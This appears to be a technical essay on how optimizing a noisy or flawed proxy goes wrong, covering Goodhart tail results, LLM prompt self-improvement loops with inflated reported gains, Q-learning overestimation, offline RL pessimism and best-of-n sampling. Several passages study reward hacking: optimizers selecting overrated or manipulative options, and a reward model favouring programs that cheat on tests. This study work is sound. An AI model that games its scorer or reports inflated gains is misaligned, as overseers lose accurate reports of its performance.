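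The guarantee fails when the error depends on V. Suppose the hard-to-judge options in the earlier example each have a V of −10, while the errors still average zero for every option. The highest-scoring of 100 options still has an average V of about 1.7, but the highest-scoring of 100,000 is almost always one of the bad ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that expected V has no lower bound in general. In their construction, V is never positive, and the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of V, but its tail gets thicker as V decreases. As the threshold on U rises, expected V goes to minus infinity.

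El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation algorithm that adjusts what it shows in response to a user's feedback. The proxy matches the true objective except that it underestimates how far past recommendations change the user's tastes. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the two have a correlation of 0.8. The best setting has a true value of 56,539, while the setting with the highest proxy score has a true value of 986. They do not consider this compelling evidence about real systems, and they chose the flaw themselves. But the mistake is an ordinary one, and it made the proxy misleading at the settings with the highest proxy scores.

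*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) goes much further than this mathematics, arguing that a strong Goodhart regime "plausibly represents the default" for general-purpose AI and that developers should limit optimization because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The tail theorems alone do not support calling this the default, since they give the opposite result for light-tailed, independent errors, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. Dependence between error and true value is a better reason to worry, because unusual or manipulative options are plausibly both harder to judge and worse than ordinary ones. How often that holds is an empirical question that these proofs do not address.

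### A small average error and a worthless choice

A proxy can also have systematic errors that more data does not correct. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives a simple example. A treatment can have any dose from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at no dose to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops steeply to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst has unlimited data on doses spread evenly over the range and fits a straight line through the origin. The fit has a mean squared error of only about 0.003, because its large errors are all in the last hundredth of the range. But the fitted line rises over the whole range, so the dose with the highest predicted outcome is 1, where the prediction is 0.995 and the true outcome is 0.

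The usual precaution of checking the model against a second one trained on fresh data would not help, because the second model would produce the same line. Weaker selection would reduce the damage, which depends on choosing the exact maximum or something very close to it. A quantilizer that drew at random from the tenth of doses with the highest predictions would get an average outcome of 0.91, and one that drew from the top hundredth would get 0.5. Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sharp drop may be unlikely with a single dose, but they argue that problems with many variables leave much more room for small regions where the model is wrong.

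Even a model of the right form can mislead if the analyst regularizes it, which means shrinking its coefficients toward zero to keep them stable. In another example, refugees could go to either of two cities, and each person's outcome is the same in both. Almost all past placements were in one city, so it is hard to tell from the data whether a personal trait has a general effect or an additional effect specific to that city. Regularization splits the effect evenly between the two. The model then predicts gains from sending some people to the other city, and models trained on separate data predict the same gains.

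Bastani and colleagues then simulated refugee placement across 43 locations, with employment chances set so that no assignment could beat a random one. Evaluating assignments with a predictive model still produced estimated gains of around 60%, within the 22–75% range that published studies had estimated. Of 55 papers on data-driven decisions that they found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 used this kind of evaluation. Real placement algorithms may still be useful. One of the research groups that Bastani and colleagues criticized has since found gains using estimates that do not rely on a predictive model.

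### Systems that rewrite their own instructions

The curse also affects language models that improve themselves by proposing changes and keeping the ones that score better. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models, a family of open-weight language models, rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model received its current instruction and four of its failures, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a small set of test items, the same in every round, and adopted the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 items not used for selection.

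They fixed their main hypotheses in advance and ran each of four combinations of model and task eight times. When the loop selected on 16 items, its final score overstated the model's accuracy on the separate items by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 items, it overstated accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Their model of the loop is close to the Gaussian example. The best rewrite's true advantage over the average rewrite is a fraction of its measured advantage, and that fraction depends on how much the rewrites really differ compared with the noise. The fraction is one half in the Gaussian example and ranged from 1% to 51% in the experiments with 16 items.

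Most rewrites after the first round made the model worse, which makes it more likely that an apparent improvement is due to chance. Hu and Tang show that if all the rewrites are equally harmful and each round uses fresh items, accuracy drifts downward while every change the loop adopts appears to be a gain. In practice the loops mostly did better than that. For the smaller of the two models, real accuracy on a question-classification task rose by 13.7 points with 16 selection items and by 24.2 points with 256. On a task classifying bank customers' queries, the score on the 16 selection items rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy ended 0.6 points below the start, a difference well within the noise. An earlier exploratory run had suggested a real loss on that task, but the loss did not replicate.

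Reusing the items can also slow the loop down. Once the loop accepts a version that scored well by luck, later versions have to beat that inflated score, so the loop may reject real improvements. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, agents build value estimates on other estimates, and the bias can compound over time steps. Hu and Tang found signs that an inflated score makes the loop more cautious, but they could not tell whether it missed real gains as a result. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not improve complete runs.

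A newer model that started from an already good instruction did no better. With 16 items, its reported gains on the two classification tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but its real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second. For the automatic prompt optimizer GEPA, the reported gain on classifying questions was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. Hu and Tang tested only instructions, on tasks with clear right answers, so agents that modify their own code could behave differently. They recommend scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items that the loop never uses for selection, which takes about a tenth as many evaluations as a run with 16 items. This removes the average bias in the reported gain, but a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points, roughly as much as a typical gain.

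## Overestimation in Q-learning

An agent that builds new estimates on the highest of its old ones is subject to the optimizer's curse at every step. Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, works this way. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and learns which actions earn more reward. A Q-learning agent keeps a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each action a that it can take in each state s. This is an estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes a and then acts as well as possible. A reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

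After taking a in s, the agent observes a reward r and a new state s′, and updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The update moves Q(s, a) toward the target, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), and α sets the size of the adjustment. The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The target uses the highest estimate in s′ as a substitute for the value of the best action there, which makes it subject to the optimizer's curse.

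### Ten equally good actions

Suppose s′ has ten actions, each truly worth 0, and the estimates have independent standard normal errors. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54. With γ = 0.9, the target for Q(s, a) is too high by 1.39 on average.

Now suppose that every state is like this and that new errors of the same size arise at every backup, meaning every update of one state's values from the next state's. If the Q-values in s′ are already too high by B, the Q-values one step earlier will be too high by 0.9 × (B + 1.54). The overestimate is 1.39 after one backup, 2.63 after two and about 9 after ten. It levels off where B = 0.9 × (B + 1.54), which gives

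B = 0.9 × 1.54 / 0.1 ≈ 13.9

even though nothing the agent can do is worth more than 0. With γ = 0.99 the limit would be about 152. Real errors are usually kinder than this, because a small α averages over many targets and so shrinks the noise that the next maximum acts on.

Overestimation does not require the errors to be independent or random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m−1)). For ten actions and C = 1, the overestimate is at least a third.

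Weaker selection reduces the bias. If the target used the average of the five highest estimates instead of the single highest, the error per backup would fall from 1.54 to 0.74 and the limit from 13.9 to about 6.7. A softmax, which is an exponential tilt over the actions, also reduces the bias, and *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) lists it among the established remedies. But when the actions differ in value, a softer target estimates the value of an agent that sometimes takes worse actions.

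### When overestimates change what the agent does

An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value behaves the same if every Q-value is too high by 13.9. Overestimates do harm when they are larger for some actions than for others. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses between two doors. The first leads to the ten worthless actions, and the second leads to one action that the agent knows is worth 1. The first door's estimate averages 1.39 and the second's is 0.9, so the agent will usually choose the worthless door.

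The overestimates can differ between states even when the noise is the same everywhere. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) were the first to analyse the problem, in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They considered an agent that gets a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before. The correct Q-values rise as the agent gets closer to the goal, which is how it finds its way. If the errors are uniform between −ε and ε, and a state has n equally good actions, each backup adds γc to the estimate on average, where c = ε(n−1)/(n+1). With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the action that enters the goal has a correct value of 1, but the action one step earlier gets about 1.01, and the estimates keep rising with distance toward 1.27. The agent then prefers to stay away from the goal. Thrun and Schwartz prove that this reversal happens whenever γ exceeds 1/(1+c), which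 is 0.9375 here.

A lower γ avoids the reversal but makes the values of distant states hard to tell apart. Under slightly different assumptions, they calculate that an agent with five actions and a 60-step path to the goal needs errors below 0.0094, whatever γ it uses. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Even with the best of their six ways of approximating the Q-values, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. Another of the six often learned values that were too high by 10 or more, although no sequence of actions could earn more than 1.

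### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

In *Double Q-learning* (2010), the computer scientist Hado van Hasselt proposed that the agent keep two tables of Q-values, A and B, and use each experience to update only one of them. To update A, the agent finds the action in s′ with the highest value in A, but uses B's value for that action in the target. Because B's values come from different experiences, the luck that put the action at the top of A doesn't raise its value in B. This is cross-fitting applied at every backup, and it removes the bias entirely in the ten-action example.

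In his roulette experiment, the agent can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about five cents on average, or walk away with $0. After 100,000 rounds in which Q-learning updated every action, it valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Because the bets were overrated almost equally, the agent could still compare them with one another reasonably well. But walking away ends the game, so no maximum enters its target and its value stays at $0, and an agent following these estimates would gamble forever. A learning rate that shrinks more slowly lowered the estimates for the bets to about $9.60, while Double Q-learning approached the right values much faster.

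Double Q-learning can underestimate action values. If A sometimes picks the wrong action, B gives an unbiased estimate of a worse action's value, and van Hasselt proves that the average estimate is then below the best action's value. With two actions worth 1 and 0 and standard normal errors, A picks the worse action 24% of the time, so the target uses 0.76 on average instead of 1.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver then adapted the idea to DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network instead of a table and learned to play Atari video games from the screen. DQN already computes its targets with an older copy of its network. Their version, Double DQN, differs only in choosing the next action with the current network and scoring it with the older copy.

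"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" (van Hasselt et al., 2015) measured overestimation by comparing the average Q-value during play with the reward the trained agent collected. DQN overestimated in all 49 games tested. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose steeply, and Double DQN was more stable in both. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, Double DQN raised the median score over the 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7%, and the mean from 241.1% to 330.3%. But DQN played Pong optimally despite a slight overestimate, and switching to Double DQN lowered the Centipede score from 63% to 21%.

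### The same bias without an argmax

The Q-learning target uses an exact maximum over a short list of actions. A robot that controls its joints with continuous forces has no such list, so actor-critic methods train one network, the critic, to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to output an action. Training adjusts the actor in small steps that raise the critic's estimate. Yudkowsky's point about agents that follow a gradient suggests that the actor will also learn to choose actions the critic overestimates.

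Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that even a small policy update toward actions the critic scores higher produces an overestimate, as long as the critic's estimates aren't already too low on average. They also found clear overestimation in simulated walking tasks. The bias therefore depends on selecting for high estimates, which doesn't require taking an exact maximum.

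Double DQN's fix hardly helped here because the actor changes so slowly that the current and older networks make nearly the same estimates, with nearly the same errors. Fujimoto and colleagues instead trained two critics and used the lower of their two estimates in the target, in an algorithm they called TD3. Without this minimum, TD3's average return fell from 4,185 to 850 on a task with a simulated four-legged "ant" and from 4,565 to 2,579 on a two-legged walker, but it was slightly higher on a third task, HalfCheetah. TD3 also makes selection less sharp by adding a little random noise to the next action when it computes the target, which reduces the effect of narrow spikes in the critic's estimates.

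Taking the minimum introduces its own bias. The table gives the average error of the value used in the target, before discounting, when all errors are independent and standard normal.

| Value used in the target | Ten actions worth 0 | Two actions worth 1 and 0 | Only one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest estimate (Q-learning) | +1.54 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Second estimate of that action (Double Q-learning) | 0 | −0.24 | 0 |
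| Lower of the two estimates of that action (clipped minimum) | −0.05 | −0.58 | −0.56 |

The clipped minimum almost cancels the bias when there are ten equal actions, but it falls well below the true value when there are few actions to choose from. An error of −0.56 at every backup would add up to about −5 with γ = 0.9. Fujimoto and colleagues accept this underestimation because the actor avoids underrated actions, whereas it seeks out overrated ones and spreads their errors. By contrast, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) describes how the minimum turns disagreement between critics into a lasting underestimate that can hinder learning, and adds a penalty for large disagreements.

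### Overestimates that help

An agent that overrates an unfamiliar action will try it, and the action may turn out to be good. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Maxmin Q-learning* with a small environment. From the start, the agent can go right and receive nothing, or go left to a state with eight actions whose rewards are very noisy. When the noisy rewards averaged +0.1, Q-learning found the best policy fastest, and Double Q-learning settled on a worse one. When they averaged −0.1, all the methods found the best policy, with Double Q-learning the fastest.

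Maxmin Q-learning takes the minimum of N estimates for each action and then the maximum over actions, so a designer can adjust the bias by choosing N. With eight actions, its bias formula, which assumes equally good actions and uniform errors, gives a positive bias at N = 3 and a negative one at N = 4. The best N depends on whether the noisy parts of the environment are also the valuable ones, which the designer usually doesn't know beforehand.

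Overestimation is still a poor substitute for deliberate exploration. Exploration bonuses for uncertainty shrink as the agent gains experience, while Q-learning still overrated the roulette bets after 100,000 tries. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to reinforcement learning theory, calls the overrating of untried actions benign for exploration but notes that it can make a network's parameters explode and leave the network less able to learn.

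### Recent work

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimates in 56 of 57 Atari games, because the older network is only a delayed copy of the current one. They trained two sets of Q-values that update each other, as in van Hasselt's original algorithm, with most of the network shared between them. Compared with Double DQN, this reduced overestimation in 42 games, raised scores in 47, and raised the aggregate score by 31%.

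Further separation of the two estimates reduced the bias more but did not improve play. Two entirely separate networks often underestimated action values and gained 23% over Double DQN instead of 31%. On a subset of 11 games, giving each network its own data too lowered the estimates further and made the agent substantially worse. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that the separation also disrupts other parts of training, so the size of the bias alone doesn't predict the score.

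For simulated robots, the clipped minimum is no longer always necessary. In *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic*, Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2024) trained a critic about seven times the usual size, with layer normalization (which keeps the signals inside a network on a steady scale) and other stabilizers. They replaced the minimum of the two critics with the average, and performance improved greatly without overestimation. The stabilizers were essential. On the hardest tasks, with a simulated dog, the average Q-value was 58 with their network and about 120,000 with a plain one, and the plain network's return was less than a quarter as high.

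In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots without layer normalization and found that the minimum was still generally better, though they recommend tuning the choice for each task. The two groups' results are consistent if the minimum mainly compensates for an unstable critic. Researchers are still working on harder cases, such as problems with very many discrete actions, where the maximum is taken over more estimates that may be wrong.

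### A noisy estimate of the right objective

In all these cases the reward is what the designer wants, and only the agent's estimate of future reward is wrong, so more experience reduces the error. *ADDQ* (2025) shows that in a simple problem with k actions, normally distributed rewards and n episodes, Q-learning's overestimate is at least of the order of √(k log k / n). Four times as many episodes halve this lower bound. With a table of Q-values and unlimited experience of every action, both Q-learning and Double Q-learning converge to the correct values. But a neural network of limited size may keep some error however much data it sees, as Thrun and Schwartz warned.

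Acting on an overestimate also helps to correct it. If an agent overrates an action, it takes that action more often, receives less than it expected and lowers the estimate. An agent that learns only from recorded data cannot try the action, so it cannot correct its estimate this way.

It also depends on the reward being right. If the reward counts smiles or buckets of water, an agent that tries the extreme option receives a high reward, and its experience confirms the estimate. Seo and colleagues met a mild version of this when they trained a humanoid robot with a reward function that other developers had tuned for a different algorithm, PPO. That reward produced a natural walk with PPO, but with FastTD3 it produced abrupt arm movements that made the gait unusable on a real robot. Better Q-values would not have helped, because they would still have estimated the wrong reward. Seo and colleagues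 fixed the gait by adding stronger penalties to the reward function.

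## Learning from fixed data: untried actions and pessimism

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records, such as logs of human driving or hospital treatment, and cannot try other actions to see what happens. Each record holds a state, the action someone took there, the reward and the next state. Developers use this approach when trial and error would be expensive or dangerous.

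The Q-learning target takes its maximum over every action in the next state, though the dataset may contain only one or two of them. A neural network estimates values for the other actions by extrapolating from similar ones, and some of those estimates will be far too high. The maximum selects these overestimates, and an offline agent cannot correct them by trying the actions.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error. The main cause is a lack of data near the action in question. Even with plenty of data, the network may fit common actions closely but fit the new policy's actions poorly.

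### How badly it fails

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. They used DDPG, an actor-critic algorithm, and gave it three kinds of records:

- everything another DDPG agent had experienced in a million steps of training, with a lot of noise in its actions for variety
- the experience of a DDPG agent that was still training, with both agents learning from the same growing set of records
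- a million steps by a trained expert

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data in all three cases. The gap appeared in every trial even when both agents ran the same algorithm on the same growing dataset. When trained on the expert's data, the offline agent soon began taking actions the expert would not have taken, and its value estimates diverged. DQN's value estimates were also unstable, so the failure affects agents that use argmax as well as agents that follow a gradient.

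In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) compared several methods on a standard benchmark where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The table shows some of their results for SAC (an ordinary actor-critic algorithm), a network that copies the recorded actions, and their own method, conservative Q-learning.

| Records | SAC | Copying | Conservative Q-learning |
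|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Hopper, medium-quality policy | 0.8 | 29.0 | 58.0 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.7 | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| Hopper, random and expert mixed | 5.6 | 10.1 | 110.5 |

SAC learned almost nothing from a million good examples of hopping, which contain little information about bad actions. Of these four cases, it clearly beat copying the recorded actions only on the HalfCheetah data, where random actions covered many possibilities.

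Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, as TD3 does, was not enough to prevent overestimation. On the medium-quality Hopper data, an agent that did this overestimated its own value by 26 trillion. Taking the lowest of twenty critics' estimates still left an overestimate of 885,000.

### Staying with recorded actions

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which takes the maximum only over actions similar to those in the records. BCQ trains a generative model on the recorded actions in each state, draws n actions from it, adjusts each one slightly and takes the one with the highest Q-value. This is best-of-n with recorded behaviour as the reference distribution. With n = 1 and no adjustment, BCQ imitates the recorded behaviour, and with a very large n and unlimited adjustments it approaches ordinary Q-learning.

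BCQ matched or beat the recorded behaviour in every test. In one test, the records came from an expert who acted at random 30% of the time and noisily the rest of the time. BCQ did far better than this expert, while copying the recorded actions and ordinary deep reinforcement learning both did poorly. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for a deterministic environment and a table of Q-values, restricting the maximum to recorded actions gives the best policy that stays within the records, as long as the records consist of complete runs. On Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing algorithms did worse than the policy that had collected the data, and that a version of BCQ outperformed them all.

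### Lowering the values of untried actions

Conservative Q-learning lets the agent consider any action but trains the network to give low values to untried ones. It minimizes

α · ( E[log Σ exp Q(s, a)] − E[Q(s, a_rec)] ) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a_rec) − target)²]

where a_rec is the recorded action, the sum runs over all actions, and α sets the degree of caution. The last term is ordinary Q-learning. The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it pushes down whichever actions currently have the highest values. The remaining term pushes up the values of recorded actions.

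Suppose the network gives an untried action a value of 3 and the only recorded action a value of 1. The log-sum-exp term pushes down each action's value in proportion to exp(Q), so 88% of the push falls on the untried action. If the untried action's value drops to −1, its share falls to 12%. The method therefore pushes hardest on the actions a maximizer would choose.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a large enough α keeps the estimated value of the agent's policy at or below its true value. On the three sets of Hopper records they checked, the estimates were too low by 7 to 43, instead of too high by thousands or trillions. Developers apply the same principle to reward models for language models by lowering unreliable scores.

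### Never asking about untried actions

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced implicit Q-learning in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021). It trains an additional network, v(s), using only the Q-values of recorded actions, with the loss

|τ − 1[u < 0]| · u², where u = Q(s, a_rec) − v(s)

The term 1[u < 0] equals 1 when v(s) is above the Q-value and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally, and v(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. At τ = 0.9, errors where v(s) is too low are weighted nine times as heavily as errors where it is too high, so v(s) moves toward the value of the best recorded action. If half the records in a state take an action worth 1 and the other half take one worth 0, v(s) is exactly τ. The Q-network then learns from the target r + γ · v(s′), which contains no maximum over actions.

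The method trains a policy to copy the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q − v)), which is an exponential tilt of the recorded behaviour. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) notes that β sets where the policy falls between copying the records and choosing greedily.

Setting τ too high hurts performance even though every action comes from the recorded data. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ reduced the method's total return by 16.2%. The optimizer's curse probably explains part of this, because the Q-values of recorded actions are noisy too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a balance between using the best recorded actions and avoiding that noise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the broader point that offline agents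 can improve on their data without explicitly maximizing over actions the data do not support.

### The guarantee behind pessimism

An example with eleven actions shows why lowering uncertain scores works. Suppose the records contain 100 trials of an action worth 1 and one trial of each of ten actions worth 0, and every recorded reward has a standard normal error. If each action's score is its average recorded reward, the score is off by about 0.1 for the good action and about 1 for each of the others. The highest score among the ten worthless actions is 1.54 on average, so an agent that picks the action with the highest score picks a worthless one 82% of the time. More records of the good action would hardly help, because the agent's mistakes come from errors in the other scores.

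Now suppose the agent first subtracts three standard errors from each score (0.3 for the good action and 3 for each of the others). It still picks the action with the highest adjusted score, but that action is worthless only about 0.1% of the time.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, prove a general result of this kind. For a single choice, let U(a) be the estimated value of an action, V(a) its true value and Γ(a) the penalty. Assume that every estimate is within Γ(a) of the truth, which holds 97% of the time in the example. If â is the action with the highest U − Γ and a* is the best action, then

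V(â) ≥ U(â) − Γ(â) ≥ U(a*) − Γ(a*) ≥ V(a*) − 2Γ(a*)

The middle inequality holds because â has the highest penalized score, and the other two follow from the assumption. The agent therefore loses at most 2Γ(a*), which depends only on how well the records cover the best action. If the records hardly cover that action, the same argument shows that the agent does nearly as well as the best action they cover well.

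Without the penalty, the same steps give a loss of up to Γ(a*) + Γ(â). The extra term, Γ(â), is the uncertainty about the chosen action, and argmax tends to choose actions with large errors. To guarantee a small loss, a plain argmax needs good coverage of every action it might choose.

For problems with many steps, Jin and colleagues work backward from the last step and subtract a penalty from the estimated value at each one. The penalty is the exploration bonus from online learning with its sign reversed. The resulting policy falls short of the best policy by at most twice the total penalty along the path the best policy would take. If the records cover that path well, this gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of recorded runs. For problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better.

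The guarantee requires a penalty that bounds the error, which is hard to construct for a neural network. Kumar and colleagues note that methods based on explicit uncertainty estimates had generally performed poorly offline, because the estimates have to be very accurate. The guarantee also assumes that the recorded rewards are the ones the designer cares about.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

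In some cases pessimism also protects against wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. On Hopper, agents trained on these wrong rewards often outperformed both the policy that collected the data and a network that copied it. Some outperformed agents trained on the true rewards.

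Part of the explanation is how the benchmark's creators collected the data. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about anything outside the recordings, so it prefers to stay in situations where they continue, whatever the reward. In Hopper, longer recordings also show better performance, because a robot that stays upright travels further. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximizes its given reward subject to staying within the data over the long run. If every policy that stays within the data is good, the choice of reward has little effect on how well the agent performs.

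They also used this effect deliberately, deleting all the unsafe steps from a safety benchmark's records and then running ordinary offline algorithms. The results, which they call preliminary, were comparable to those of the best specialized safety methods, although the agents still behaved unsafely on one group of tasks.

The effect disappears when an agent can stay within the data and still behave badly. All the HalfCheetah recordings are 1,000 steps long, so their length does not indicate quality, and agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than the recorded behaviour. On HalfCheetah data that mixed medium and expert play, scores fell as the rewards got further from the true ones. Agents also needed better rewards when the data came from many different policies, because there were more ways to stay within it. More varied data can therefore make an agent with a bad proxy perform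 worse.

The algorithm also mattered, as conservative Q-learning did badly with wrong rewards on most datasets from a two-legged walker, even where more strongly pessimistic algorithms succeeded. Li and colleagues warn that an agent that stays close to its data will keep any social biases in that data, and that changing the rewards may not easily remove them. Their results also make benchmark scores harder to interpret, since a high score on Hopper may owe little to the reward.

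### The cost of too much caution

A cautious agent can miss good actions that are rare in the data. Kumar and colleagues show that their method implicitly charges a policy π, in each state, a penalty proportional to

Σ π(a) · (π(a)/π_rec(a) − 1)

where π_rec is the recorded behaviour. For a policy that always takes one action, this equals 1/p − 1, where p is the share of records that contain the action. An action that appears in half the records costs 1, and one that appears in 1% of them costs 99. But 1% of a million records is 10,000 trials, which is plenty for estimating the action's value. The penalties of Jin and colleagues depend on the number of trials, so they would be small in this case.

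*Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found this weakness in two simulated robots that learned from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. Conservative Q-learning performed worse as the share of random behaviour rose. Implicit Q-learning has a similar limitation. If only 1% of the records for a state contain an action worth 1 and the rest contain one worth 0, v(s) is only 0.08 at τ = 0.9.

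Kumar and colleagues prove that a smaller α is enough when there are more records, so a developer with plenty of data can be less cautious. But choosing α well is difficult without trying the resulting policy.

### Designing proteins and materials

The same problem appears when engineers choose a single design. They fit a model, called a surrogate, to the results of past experiments and search for the design with the highest predicted score. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* that valid designs often occupy a thin part of the space of possible inputs. Searching for higher predicted scores can easily lead out of that part, to designs that are poor or do not work at all.

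Their remedy resembles conservative Q-learning. They take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the surrogate's predictions, starting from recorded designs, to find inputs whose scores the surrogate may overestimate. They then train the surrogate to predict lower scores for those inputs and higher scores for the recorded designs. The final search also takes 50 steps, starting from the best recorded design, so it stays in the region where the training has corrected the surrogate.

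Each method proposed 128 designs for each task. The table gives the median score of these designs, averaged over eight trials.

| Task | Best recorded design | Plain gradient ascent | Conservative surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a four-legged "ant" | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| Body of the D'Kitty robot | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Controller for Hopper | 1.0 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
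| Eight-letter DNA sequence | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |

On the three robot tasks, the median design from plain gradient ascent was far worse than the best recorded one. But plain ascent did better than the conservative method on superconductors and DNA. There are only 65,536 DNA sequences of eight letters, which probably leaves little room for the search to go badly wrong. The superconductor result is harder to interpret because the benchmark scores new materials with another learned model, which may have its own errors. The same problem affects a task to design a fluorescent protein, where the best of the 128 designs scored 0.864 with either method.

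In the tasks where Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true score during the search, plain gradient ascent did well at a carefully chosen number of steps but got worse with more steps. With the conservative surrogate, the score stayed high as the steps continued. This matters because engineers who cannot run new experiments cannot see when the true score starts to fall.

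## Best-of-n sampling and the effect of a larger search budget

Developers of language models often search for high scores without gradients. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers to a prompt and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. The language model never changes, so n alone sets the optimization pressure. At n = 1 the reward model has no influence, and as n grows the procedure approaches argmax over everything the model can produce. Experimenters can also score one large pool of answers and use it to estimate the results for every smaller n, without drawing new samples for each value.

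### What n draws can reach

The KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the model's answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws, the other n−1 answers must all score lower, so the density of u is n·u^(n−1). The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, and the average of log u for the winner is −1/n, which gives

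KL = log n + (n−1) · E[log u] = log n − (n−1)/n

This is 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. Ties between scores can only lower it.

The number of draws also limits how often best-of-n can return a rare output. Best-of-n can return an output only if it draws it, so if the output has probability p under the reference distribution, best-of-n returns it with probability at most 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. The same limit applies to a whole class of outputs, such as all programs that cheat on a test. If one program in a million cheats, best-of-1,000 returns a cheating program at most 0.1% of the time, however highly the reward model rates cheating. A quantilizer has the same kind of limit, with 1/q in place of n. A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection. A selection rule limited only to a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the reference distribution could return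 a one-in-a-million output about 48% of the time.

The limit loosens as people search more. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that log n grows slowly but without bound, and that the chance of finding a rare exploit depends on its base probability and the number of draws.

### Choosing again at every step

When an agent uses best-of-n at each step, selection can make each action at most n times as likely as under the reference distribution. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions, so a sequence of T actions can become at most nᵀ times as likely. For best-of-4 over ten steps, that limit is 4¹⁰, or about a million. Drawing four complete ten-step runs and keeping the best one also samples forty actions, but the limit is only 4.

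Most of this difference does not show up in the KL divergence. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats per step, so ten steps add up to at most 6.4 nats, the same as choosing once among about 1,600 complete runs.

The increase approaches the worst-case factor of nᵀ only when the proxy scores the harmful action highest at every step and each of those actions is rare. Suppose a harmful plan needs ten actions, each of which the reference model takes a quarter of the time. Without selection, the plan's probability is about one in a million. If the proxy scores all ten actions highest, best-of-4 at each step raises that to 2.2%, a factor of about 23,000. Harm that requires only one bad action doesn't compound in this way. If each of ten steps has a small chance p of disaster, selection raises the total from about 10p to at most about 40p.

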